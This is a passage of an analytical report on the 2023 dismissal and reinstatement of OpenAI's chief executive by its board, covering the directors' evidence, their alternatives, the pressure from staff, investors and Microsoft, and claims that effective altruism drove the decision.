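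A board doesn't have to prove deceit before it acts, though. If its members can't rely on the chief executive, whatever his reasons, and have no other regular source of information, they can't do their job. They can replace him or find another source. OpenAI moved to add another source only after the crisis. In December 2023, a year after Toner had needed to ask for the paperwork herself, the company announced that an advisory group would send safety reports to the board as well as to executives, and that the board could reverse the executives' decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

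## The decision to dismiss Altman

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's six directors could not agree on a seventh. Electing one took four votes, which nobody could count on. One or two new members could decide who controlled the board, so Altman and the outside directors had reason to reject each other's candidates. Then Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from the board over a paper she had co-written.

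### The paper and the attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Toner and her co-authors examined costly signals, which are statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to follow through. For example, a government that makes a promise in public damages its reputation if it breaks the promise. Most of the paper is about states, but the last of its three case studies, on the release of language models, discusses OpenAI and Anthropic.

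When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card" describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Toner and her co-authors thought the card had done little to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, and had given up revenue by waiting. Toner and her co-authors wrote that this delay was a credible signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

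An OpenAI director had therefore published a comparison that favoured a competitor. According to a New York Times report that November, Altman objected that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper, though she later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how it would look. Even Ilya Sutskever, who soon voted with her to dismiss Altman, disliked it. In an October 2025 deposition, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he called it a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate".

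Altman's complaint was reasonable, since most companies would expect a director to raise such criticism privately first. But Toner wrote the paper as a researcher, and her duty as a director was to the charity's mission, which a careless release could damage. If criticising a release in public had been grounds for removal, directors who cared about safety would have had to give up either their board seats or their work.

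To remove Toner against her will, Altman needed four of the six votes. He had his own and Greg Brockman's, and he had reason to expect Sutskever's, because Sutskever had discussed her removal with him and supported it at least at one point. He still needed Adam D'Angelo's or Tasha McCauley's. According to the New York Times, Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, and McCauley said this was false. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that directors compared notes and that some felt Altman had misrepresented them. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

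These reports rely on unnamed sources, but the incident probably did more to turn the directors against Altman than its size suggests, because they could check what he had said by asking McCauley. They had needed documents or help from the staff to check what he had told them about a product or a safety review.

If Toner had left, Sutskever would have held the deciding vote on a board of five. He could still have joined D'Angelo and McCauley to dismiss Altman, or he could have joined Altman and Brockman to elect new directors of their choice. Sutskever had given Altman reason to expect his support.

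### Sutskever's memos

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever decided to confide in her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board majority that was, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam".

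Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The memo's examples included these:

- Altman had misled Mira Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.
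- He had told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- Years earlier, he had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demand to run all research and have Brockman fired.
- He had subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback.
- The start-up investor Y Combinator, which he used to lead, had pushed him out for similar behaviour.

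Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots, including her own written review of Altman and text messages between him and Brockman. Her testimony at the 2026 trial supports the general accusation. According to Khaleej Times, she said she was concerned that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him about Pachocki's role, but much of the rest of his evidence was secondhand at best. He got the Y Combinator story from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he didn't check it with Lightcap. He also didn't ask the lawyer Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or find out whether the model had gone through the safety review. He testified that it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the people he named, and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he has since learned "the critical importance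 of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He doesn't know whether they did, and he didn't recall discussing it with them. An independent check would have been useful because Sutskever had a grievance of his own. The New York Times reported that he had threatened to resign over Pachocki's promotion that autumn. This might have affected which screenshots he chose and how he read them, though it doesn't make them less genuine.

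The directors also had their own experience of Altman, and the Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had complained to the board about him. According to Local News Matters, McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", which she listed as resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff. These sources overlap, however. If Murati was one of the leaders who complained, her account reached the directors twice, directly and through Sutskever, and they should have counted it once.

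Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, in an email set to disappear. He was worried about leaks and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman.

The second memo probably explains why accounts of the length differ. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation reported about 70 pages. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises these pages as messages from OpenAI's Slack meant to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. The 52 pages in the court exhibit are about Altman. If the New Yorker counted both memos, the one on Brockman would be about 18 pages. That length is a guess, because Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo when they questioned Sutskever.

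Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which the future of humanity might depend, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Toner gave a more modest account at the trial, saying that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

### What else the directors could have done

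The board could have warned Altman and given him a few months to change. That would have been fairest and easiest to defend later. But outside directors had complained months before about the ChatGPT release and still didn't trust him to keep them informed. A warning with examples would also have exposed Murati, who, if the memo was right, had already suffered for criticising him. And Altman could have used those months to win back Sutskever.

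An outside inquiry would have been much better at finding out what had happened, but the directors had good reason to fear that they could not keep it secret, because investigators would have had to interview people. At least six colleagues could have confirmed or corrected parts of Sutskever's memo. If each had a one in ten chance of telling Altman, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would tell him was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

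They could also have elected new directors before deciding about Altman. The deadlock had prevented this until Sutskever joined the other three, giving them the four votes needed to elect a director or dismiss a chief executive. An experienced newcomer would have made the majority less dependent on Sutskever. But finding one takes weeks, and the vote would have shown Altman that he had lost Sutskever's support. However, the directors could have found a candidate quietly and elected that person on the day they dismissed Altman.

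In theory, Sutskever had another way to remove Altman. The New Yorker reported that Altman, when he became chief executive, had promised to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three men confirmed this, though Brockman called the promise informal. The board was alarmed when it learned of the arrangement, according to thezvi. The promise was no use to Sutskever in 2023 because Brockman would never have asked Altman to resign.

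The remaining option was to dismiss Altman. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that if Altman suspected what was coming, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Speed also mattered, because Altman might notice or one of the four directors might waver if they waited.

These are good reasons for acting suddenly, but not for making a final decision on the first day. The directors could have put Altman on leave and announced an outside inquiry at the same time. This would have taken the same four votes and surprised him just as much. Investigators could then have openly interviewed everyone named in the memo. Altman would have fought a suspension too, and the staff might have demanded his return within days. But the directors would have been asking people to wait for a finding, which is easier to accept than a verdict without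 published evidence. Given what the directors knew, suspending him during an inquiry was probably their best option.

### What was ready on 17 November

The four directors acted by written consent on 16 November, without notifying Altman or Brockman. That evening Sutskever texted Altman to arrange a call at noon the next day, according to a timeline Brockman posted after the announcement. When Altman joined, every director except Brockman was there, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. A few minutes later Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but could stay at the company.

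The directors said in their statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, that this had hindered their work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples, and Fortune (2023) found the wording somewhat cryptic. They also said the decision resulted from a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever later testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

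| What the directors needed | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| An interim chief executive | Murati, whom they told the night before | Her commitment to the decision itself |
| Microsoft's support | A few minutes' notice to Microsoft | Any assurance about its response |
| A public explanation | A short statement | Examples that outsiders could check |
| Advice | Lawyers | Any visible sign of a press adviser |
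| The staff's cooperation | Complaints about Altman from some senior leaders | A plan for the staff's reaction |

### Altman's account

Brockman wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". There is little reason to doubt their shock, since the directors had intended the surprise. At the trial Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he had been unaware of some of the specific accusations.

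If that is true, it is a serious criticism of the process. Someone who doesn't know the accusations can't correct the ones that are wrong, and Sutskever's memo contained several claims that nobody had checked. The directors would also have given up a useful test of their own case, because Altman's answers might have persuaded them or given them another false statement to cite.

The New Yorker described a tense call after the dismissal in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he didn't recall it. A director who already distrusted him could hear this as a confession, but an exhausted man might also say it when his colleagues tell him his whole character is the problem.

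Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own kind. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes the remark, which Musk's side raised at the trial. Altman is describing the gap between formal and real authority, though he played a part in it himself.

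### Which omissions were avoidable

The need for secrecy justifies some of the gaps in the directors' preparation. Consulting Microsoft a week earlier would have given a powerful partner with close ties to Altman time to warn him, and sounding out ordinary employees would have got the news to him within hours. But the directors could have done a good deal of preparation in private, and they no longer needed to hide anything from Altman after telling him of his dismissal at noon on 17 November.

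A fuller explanation was the easiest of these to prepare. The directors had some reasons to keep quiet, since detailed accusations might have led to a lawsuit or identified the people who had confided in them. Neither reason applies strongly to the OpenAI Startup Fund. A record could prove that Altman legally owned it, and the directors could have said from their own knowledge that he had not told them. They could have said the same about the release of ChatGPT without exposing any employee.

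Two such examples might not have persuaded anyone. Staff had just watched ChatGPT succeed worldwide, and they could have replied that a missed notification and some untidy paperwork were no reason to fire Altman. If the directors had tried their case on a press adviser bound to confidentiality, they would at least have learned how it sounded. Instead, they asked nearly everyone at the company to accept that Altman was dishonest without telling them what he had been dishonest about.

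The directors could also have foreseen the problem with Murati's position. She was both their main witness and their choice to replace Altman, so publishing her evidence would have made it look as though she had informed on her boss to get his job. She soon wanted him back, which counts against that reading but also shows that the directors had mistaken complaints about Altman for support for his removal. She had already trusted Sutskever with her screenshots, so asking her directly whether she would back a dismissal would have added little risk. They told her only the night before, when she had just hours to think about it and they had no time to find someone else.

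The directors could have prepared better for Microsoft's questions without telling the company any earlier. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was bound to want to know why they had dismissed Altman and who would now run OpenAI. They could have written out the answers beforehand and had a director ready to call Nadella as soon as Altman knew.

The directors' worst misjudgment was about how the staff would react, though it was partly excusable. Time magazine reported that they expected pressure from investors and the press but thought the executives would react differently, because senior leaders had brought them complaints. Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and the other three could reasonably have given his opinion weight. But the people who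 approached the board were those with complaints, since employees who liked working for Altman had no reason to write to a director about it. Many employees also owned equity in a company that had grown enormously under him. Even if the directors believed Sutskever, they could easily have prepared for the possibility that he was wrong by writing a letter to the staff and holding a meeting that afternoon at which they were ready to answer questions.

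## How the dismissal was reversed in five days

By the time the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The board still had all its legal powers, and no court or regulator had overturned its decision.

### From Friday to Wednesday

Greg Brockman resigned within hours of the announcement on Friday, 17 November. OpenAI's director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers also resigned. At an all-staff meeting, Ilya Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, Altman went home and planned his return with lawyers, former colleagues and friends, including Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the communications consultant Chris Lehane. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors heard secondhand reports of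 Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra).

By Saturday several investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but then missed a deadline. Employees posted hearts online to show they were ready to follow him. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about merging the two companies.

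On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's Satya Nadella as mediator. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive two days earlier, planned to rehire them both. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

On Monday, 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI employees wrote to the board that they would join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97 percent) signed, though other reports give slightly different totals. Sutskever signed too, and publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*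 (2026).

Altman exchanged messages with Microsoft's leaders on Tuesday about who should sit on a new board. The two sides reached an agreement in principle overnight, and he was chief executive again on Wednesday.

### Murati's messages

The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit made many of that weekend's private messages public. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, counts 78 texts between Murati and Altman over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that Adam D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new arrangement for the board. He said he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work and that they had to start preparing for "plan b".

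Later, while Murati was meeting the directors, Altman asked her whether the news was good or bad, because Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors didn't want Altman to join the meeting, and they wanted a new chief executive, a "rando twitch guy", in place that night. Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati hoped that Nadella could undo the appointment. Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That is hard to reconcile with reports that the board appointed Shear on Sunday, so the time may be given in another time zone.

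In one of these texts Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. She still wanted him back, even though she had supplied much of their evidence and knew it better than they did. The rest of the staff might have responded differently to a fuller explanation.

She was also writing to Microsoft. When the directors issued a second statement on Sunday standing by their decision, she told Nadella that she was not signing it. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign", because Sutskever had signed "our petition", on which her own name came first. A few hours later she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

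Helen Toner said at the trial that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". According to Toner, Murati didn't want to remain interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it.

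Toner was right about Murati's importance. If Murati, as interim chief executive, had told the staff on Friday that she had given the board evidence against Altman, they would have had to weigh the word of someone they worked with every day. But she was passive towards the directors, while her texts show that she worked hard for Altman's side.

Murati may not have had a change of heart. In September 2022, she complained to Altman in writing that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and she asked him to bring his concerns straight to her. These complaints suggest that she expected him to remain her boss. However, according to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". If he is right, she can't have been very surprised by what the directors did with her screenshots, and she could have told them beforehand that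 she wouldn't support a dismissal.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, explained her actions at a conference in June 2026. She said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's coverage.

### The search for someone to run OpenAI

Once Murati had started to bring Altman back, the directors needed another interim chief executive within hours. Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI both reportedly turned down the job before Shear accepted it.

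Shear's appointment on Sunday night, two days after the dismissal, made things worse because it showed the staff that the talks about Altman's return had failed. An outsider might have calmed them a week later, after some explanation. In their letter, they complained that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Shear wasn't hostile to the business, and he planned to have the dismissal investigated. He reportedly also threatened to leave if the directors didn't give him their full reasons for it.

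The directors also considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that Toner told the others about it on a board call. Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the board, where they expressed "excitement" (a word also reported in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*) and raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once, which is consistent with reports from November 2023 that Dario Amodei had turned the board down.

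Accounts of Toner's role differ. Marketing AI Institute writes that Sutskever said she suggested the merger, and that she publicly disputed this. But in the deposition itself, Sutskever said he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, though he remembered her as the most supportive director. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, and none of the other directors opposed it.

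A merger with Anthropic would have given OpenAI a chief executive who knew how to build large models and cared about the risks. The staff probably wouldn't have accepted it. Dozens were resigning rather than work for Shear, who had no history with the company, and Anthropic was a competitor whose founders had quit OpenAI. The proposal explains why the directors and the staff misunderstood each other. The directors were prepared to consider an end to OpenAI as an independent company, while most employees wanted above all to prevent that.

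### The share sale and the investors

Altman's dismissal came just before many employees expected to sell shares for cash. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Earlier tender offers under Altman had helped triple the company's valuation, and employees who had joined before that increase could make more from the new one than from years of salary.

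The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale at risk. The directors hadn't cancelled it, but nobody was obliged to buy, and Bloomberg reported that several investors were considering writing their stakes in OpenAI down to zero. An employee who thought only about the sale therefore had a reason to want Altman back. The sale went ahead after he returned.

Investors, reportedly including Thrive, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, also pressed directly for his return. Some considered suing, and investors had a list of replacement directors ready in case the board stepped down. But OpenAI had warned them that its mission came before their profits, so a lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain. They could have refused to invest more, but that would have hurt OpenAI over months rather than days.

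The quickest way for investors to put pressure on the board was to fund a competitor. Alfred Lin of Sequoia and Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI early, expressed interest in a new company under Altman. This gave him an alternative to joining Microsoft, though anyone who followed him would have had to wait for offices, computers and a first model.

### What Microsoft could offer and what it could withhold

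On Friday Nadella publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI, although Bloomberg reported that he was furious. Microsoft, which had committed more than $10 billion to OpenAI, seemed ready to work with Murati. Its leaders had little information and were still guessing on Sunday, the third day. That morning Scott sent colleagues what he called "our best understanding" of the dismissal, which began with Sutskever's growing disagreements with his boss (Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026)).

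Because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, the directors could not have run the company for long against Microsoft's wishes. Fortune described the computing power as a "bargaining chip" that Microsoft was working quickly to use. No public evidence shows that Nadella threatened to cut it off, and a cutoff would also have damaged Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into its own products. But he hardly had to mention the possibility, because everyone in the negotiations knew that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers.

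How much this reliance mattered also depends on what one thinks OpenAI was for. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, agreed under cross-examination that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A smaller OpenAI that did safety research and sold little might have needed less. The directors could have chosen that only if enough researchers had stayed to do the work.

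Microsoft's offer to hire everyone was much more dangerous to the board than a threat over computing power, because it took away the staff's main reason to stay. Marc Benioff of Salesforce also promised to match salaries, and the AI companies Cohere and Adept tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, but people who took these individual offers would have had to leave their colleagues behind. At Microsoft they could all keep working together under Altman, with the same supplier of computing power.

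The offer was also believable. Microsoft's shares had fallen by nearly 3 percent on Friday, but they rose by more than 2 percent to a record high after the company announced that it was hiring Altman. Investors evidently thought that Microsoft would do well out of the crisis even if OpenAI collapsed, so Nadella didn't need the directors to agree to anything. He would probably still have preferred to keep OpenAI as it was, since absorbing 770 people overnight is expensive and awkward.

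### The missing explanation

According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that nobody ever gave him a specific reason for the dismissal beyond the phrase "consistently candid" in the public statement, and he called the board's handling of it "amateur city". In an internal memo that Axios obtained, OpenAI told employees that the dismissal was not due to "malfeasance", but did not tell them what Altman had done.

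On Sunday the directors wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This was clearer than Friday's statement but still contained no example. By then Altman's allies had had two days to describe the dismissal as a "coup", which was easier to picture than a lack of candour.

When the directors did speak frankly, it went badly. Sutskever recalled the executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. Around the same time, an OpenAI lawyer told Toner that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign at once, since the dismissal might bring the company down. She told the Wall Street Journal that this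 was an attempt at intimidation, as Fortune reported in December 2023.

Toner's position was defensible, because her duty was to the charity's mission and a charity can sometimes serve its mission by closing down. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Under its Charter, OpenAI would also have fulfilled that mission if its work helped others build such systems safely. The lawyer's argument works only if the business's survival and the mission's success are the same thing, and OpenAI's founders had set up the charity because the two might conflict.

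But Toner was making this argument to people who had spent years building the company, and she hadn't given them any reason to think it was now doing harm. To justify letting OpenAI fail, the directors would have needed to show that the company under Altman was worse for the world than no OpenAI, and none of the incidents they had collected came close to showing that. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that the answer at that point was "definitely" no. Murati told Altman in a text that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If other employees heard the same, threatening to quit must have seemed like the only thing left to try, even though Murati expected the letter "wouldn't matter".

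### Why 745 people signed

The best-known fact about the crisis is how many employees signed the letter, but they could have had many reasons for signing besides confidence in Altman.

Some people signed out of loyalty. Altman had led OpenAI through its most successful years, and three researchers had resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Many were also angry about the process. The signatories wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work". Some may have resented the sudden, unexplained decision without having a view on whether it was right.

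Money probably mattered to many of the employees who signed. The share sale came at a terrible time for the board, and nobody would cite money in a public letter, so its absence from the text is weak evidence that it didn't matter. But money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 97 percent who signed must have included new employees with little equity to sell.

Peer pressure is hard to measure afterwards, but it must have grown as more employees signed. Someone who refused early was one of hundreds, but towards the end only 25 people hadn't signed, and if Altman returned, his supporters could work out who they were. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him, though she was reporting what others felt and had an obvious interest in believing that the signatures were less than sincere. Even if Altman would not have punished anyone,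 it is easy to see why a junior engineer would rather sign.

The letter wasn't entirely spontaneous either. Altman texted Murati on Sunday night to ask whether it was time to send it to the board, so he knew about it beforehand and had some influence over its timing. He was using the signatures in his negotiations while his colleagues were still collecting them, though this doesn't mean the signatures were insincere.

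Campbell's testimony is the most useful evidence about motives, because she had no reason to flatter Altman. She had left OpenAI after it dissolved her safety team, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness against the company. Signing put her in opposition to the directors who cared most about safety, but she said she had done it because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety. She had believed his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

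Murati and Sutskever also gave fear of collapse as their reason. Both had something to explain, and this was the most respectable reason available. OpenAI was in danger of collapse mainly because its employees were threatening to leave, so each person who signed out of fear gave the others more reason to fear a collapse. The directors could have stopped this early on, when a few dozen people were involved, but by Monday each employee had good reason to expect the others to go.

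### When leaving pays

A simple model shows how this works for someone who cares only about money. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that an employee's equity is worth *V* if everyone stays, and that its value falls in proportion to the share of colleagues, *p*, who leave. Staying is then worth *V*(1 − *p*). A rival employer matches a fraction *m* of the equity, so leaving is worth *mV*. Leaving pays when

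*mV* > *V*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 1 − *m*.

If no rival matches any of the equity, *m* is 0 and leaving pays only if *p* is greater than 1. That is impossible. Even someone who expects nearly everyone else to go will do slightly better by holding on to what is left. If a rival matches 80 percent, *m* is 0.8 and leaving pays as soon as more than 20 percent of colleagues go. For an employee with $1 million in equity, the choice looks like this:

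| Share of colleagues who leave | Value of staying | Value of leaving, no match | Value of leaving, 80 percent match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 10% | $900,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 20% | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 97% | $30,000 | $0 | $800,000 |

With the 80 percent match, everyone in a company of 770 people is better off staying if they expect fewer than 154 colleagues (20 percent) to leave, and better off leaving if they expect more. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. An open letter with hundreds of names on it changes what everyone expects, even if nobody has left yet.

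The share sale makes the board's position worse. Suppose the dismissal alarms investors so much that the equity loses a fifth of its value before anyone leaves. Staying is then worth 0.8*V*(1 − *p*), against 0.8*V* for leaving, and a single departure is enough to make leaving worth more. The directors would have had to reassure both the investors and nearly all the staff at the same time.

The model leaves out salaries, friendships and interest in the mission. Value doesn't really fall in proportion to departures, since losing Pachocki may have mattered more than losing fifty other people. Microsoft's offer was a hurried public promise, and nobody knows how much of the equity it would have replaced.

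More importantly, employees could sign without leaving. Most signatories presumably hoped that the threat would work and that they would keep their jobs, their equity and their chief executive. That was better than either of the outcomes in the table, so even people who had no wish to work for Microsoft had reason to sign. But a threat works only if the other side thinks it may come true. Without a matching offer from Microsoft, the directors could have guessed that most of the staff were bluffing and waited for them to calm down, but the offer made waiting very risky.

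### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff, according to Reuters. When he understood how many people might leave, he supported Altman's return. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said (Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He called the move a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt, the Observer reported.

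Sutskever had changed his mind about how much harm the dismissal would do, but not about Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that at the trial he confirmed the accusations in his memo, which had also blamed Altman for a loss of trust and productivity.

He had money at stake as well. Reuters reports that his share of OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion the following May. His lawyer wouldn't let him give a value for November 2023, but he said he hadn't been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. Money didn't always decide what he did, since he had voted to dismiss Altman, whose fundraising had made the stake so valuable, and later testified against him while still holding it.

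The other directors still had a majority after Sutskever reversed his position. Altman and Brockman had lost their seats, which left four directors, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could outvote Sutskever three to one. They could even have removed him in writing, under the same rule that had probably helped them remove Brockman. They had the formal authority to keep Shear in place for as long as they liked.

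On Friday Sutskever had defended the dismissal to his colleagues, but on Monday he signed a letter demanding that he and the other directors resign. The directors who had dismissed Altman lost the only one of them who worked at OpenAI. Hesitant researchers could no longer think that the board knew something about Altman that justified dismissing him, because Sutskever, who would have known it, had changed sides. D'Angelo was already looking for a compromise, and without D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley would have had only two of the four votes.

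### Which force would have been enough

The directors could probably have withstood pressure from the investors, who had no votes and no quick legal remedy. The investors could have cancelled the share sale and refused further funding, but Shear would have had some months to find other money or cut costs. Losing the sale would by itself have made employees unhappy. But employees who resent losing a payout don't usually give up the rest of their equity in protest, and the directors could have promised to arrange another sale.

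The board could also have withstood the executives' opposition, at least for a while. Murati, Kwon and Lightcap made the company much harder to run, but the board had the right to replace them and had already replaced Murati. Outside managers can keep a business going if its employees keep working.

Microsoft's control of the computers OpenAI used might have been enough on its own to reverse the dismissal. If Nadella had cut off access, OpenAI could not have served its customers, and no other supplier could have replaced so much capacity in a week. But he would have had to break or stretch a contract, harm Microsoft's own products, and publicly overrule a charity's board. On Friday he instead expressed confidence in OpenAI, and he might well have accepted Murati or even Shear as chief executive if the staff had been willing to work for them.

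The directors' silence weakened them against everyone else, but boards often dismiss chief executives with a sentence or two and face no consequences. Here it led to the directors' defeat because so many people were able to act on their anger. A good explanation on Friday might have kept a large minority of the staff from signing the letter. Altman might still have returned, since OpenAI could hardly have functioned after losing even half of its researchers.

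The departure of the staff would have been enough to force the reversal without any help from investors or executives. The board couldn't quickly have replaced 745 people who knew how to build and run the company's models. If they had gone, the directors would have controlled some contracts and code but had hardly anyone who could use them. Whether so many would really have left is less certain, and probably depended on Microsoft's offer of jobs. Without it, the most sought-after researchers could have found work within days, but most of the others would have had to choose between an uncertain start-up under Altman and the equity they already had.

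## Whether effective altruism drove the dismissal, and how it was blamed

Before Altman had even got his job back, many people had settled on an explanation for his dismissal that the directors never gave. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), updated on the Tuesday of the crisis, placed effective altruism at the heart of the turmoil and described a growing backlash against it. This explanation ran together three claims that need different evidence:

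- Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism.
- Its ideas influenced their votes.
- The movement organised the dismissal.

Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism are well documented. The movement's ideas plausibly influenced their votes, though people outside it had the same complaints about Altman. There is almost no evidence that the movement organised the dismissal.

### Which directors had ties

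McCauley had the closest ties to effective altruism. She sat on the board of Effective Ventures, and earlier in 2023 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had named her among a small group of its "senior figures". Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and several other effective altruist organisations. Open Philanthropy also funded her employer, CSET.

Semafor counted D'Angelo as a third director with deep ties to effective altruism. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook in its early years, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and had repeatedly voiced concerns about AI like those of effective altruists. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* counted only Toner and McCauley. Effective altruists therefore held two or three of the six board seats, and cast two or three of the four votes against Altman, depending on whether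 D'Angelo is counted.

Two is the better count of directors linked to effective altruism. D'Angelo's tie was to Moskovitz's business, and a seat on the board of an office software company is weak evidence of anyone's views on charity. If dealings with Moskovitz were enough, Altman would count too, because OpenAI had accepted the 2017 grant. Concern about AI is no better as a test, since D'Angelo and Sutskever both signed a 2023 public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but so did Murati and Altman. Semafor described Sutskever's views as generally sympathetic to effective altruism, which is probably fair, but many AI researchers outside the movement share them.

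OpenAI had told a journalist in September 2023 that "none of our board members are effective altruists", and said the directors' dealings with the movement were largely about AI safety. Because effective altruism has no membership list, the denial was not plainly false, but it is hard to reconcile with McCauley's board seat at Effective Ventures or with MacAskill's description of her.

### Signs of a safety motive

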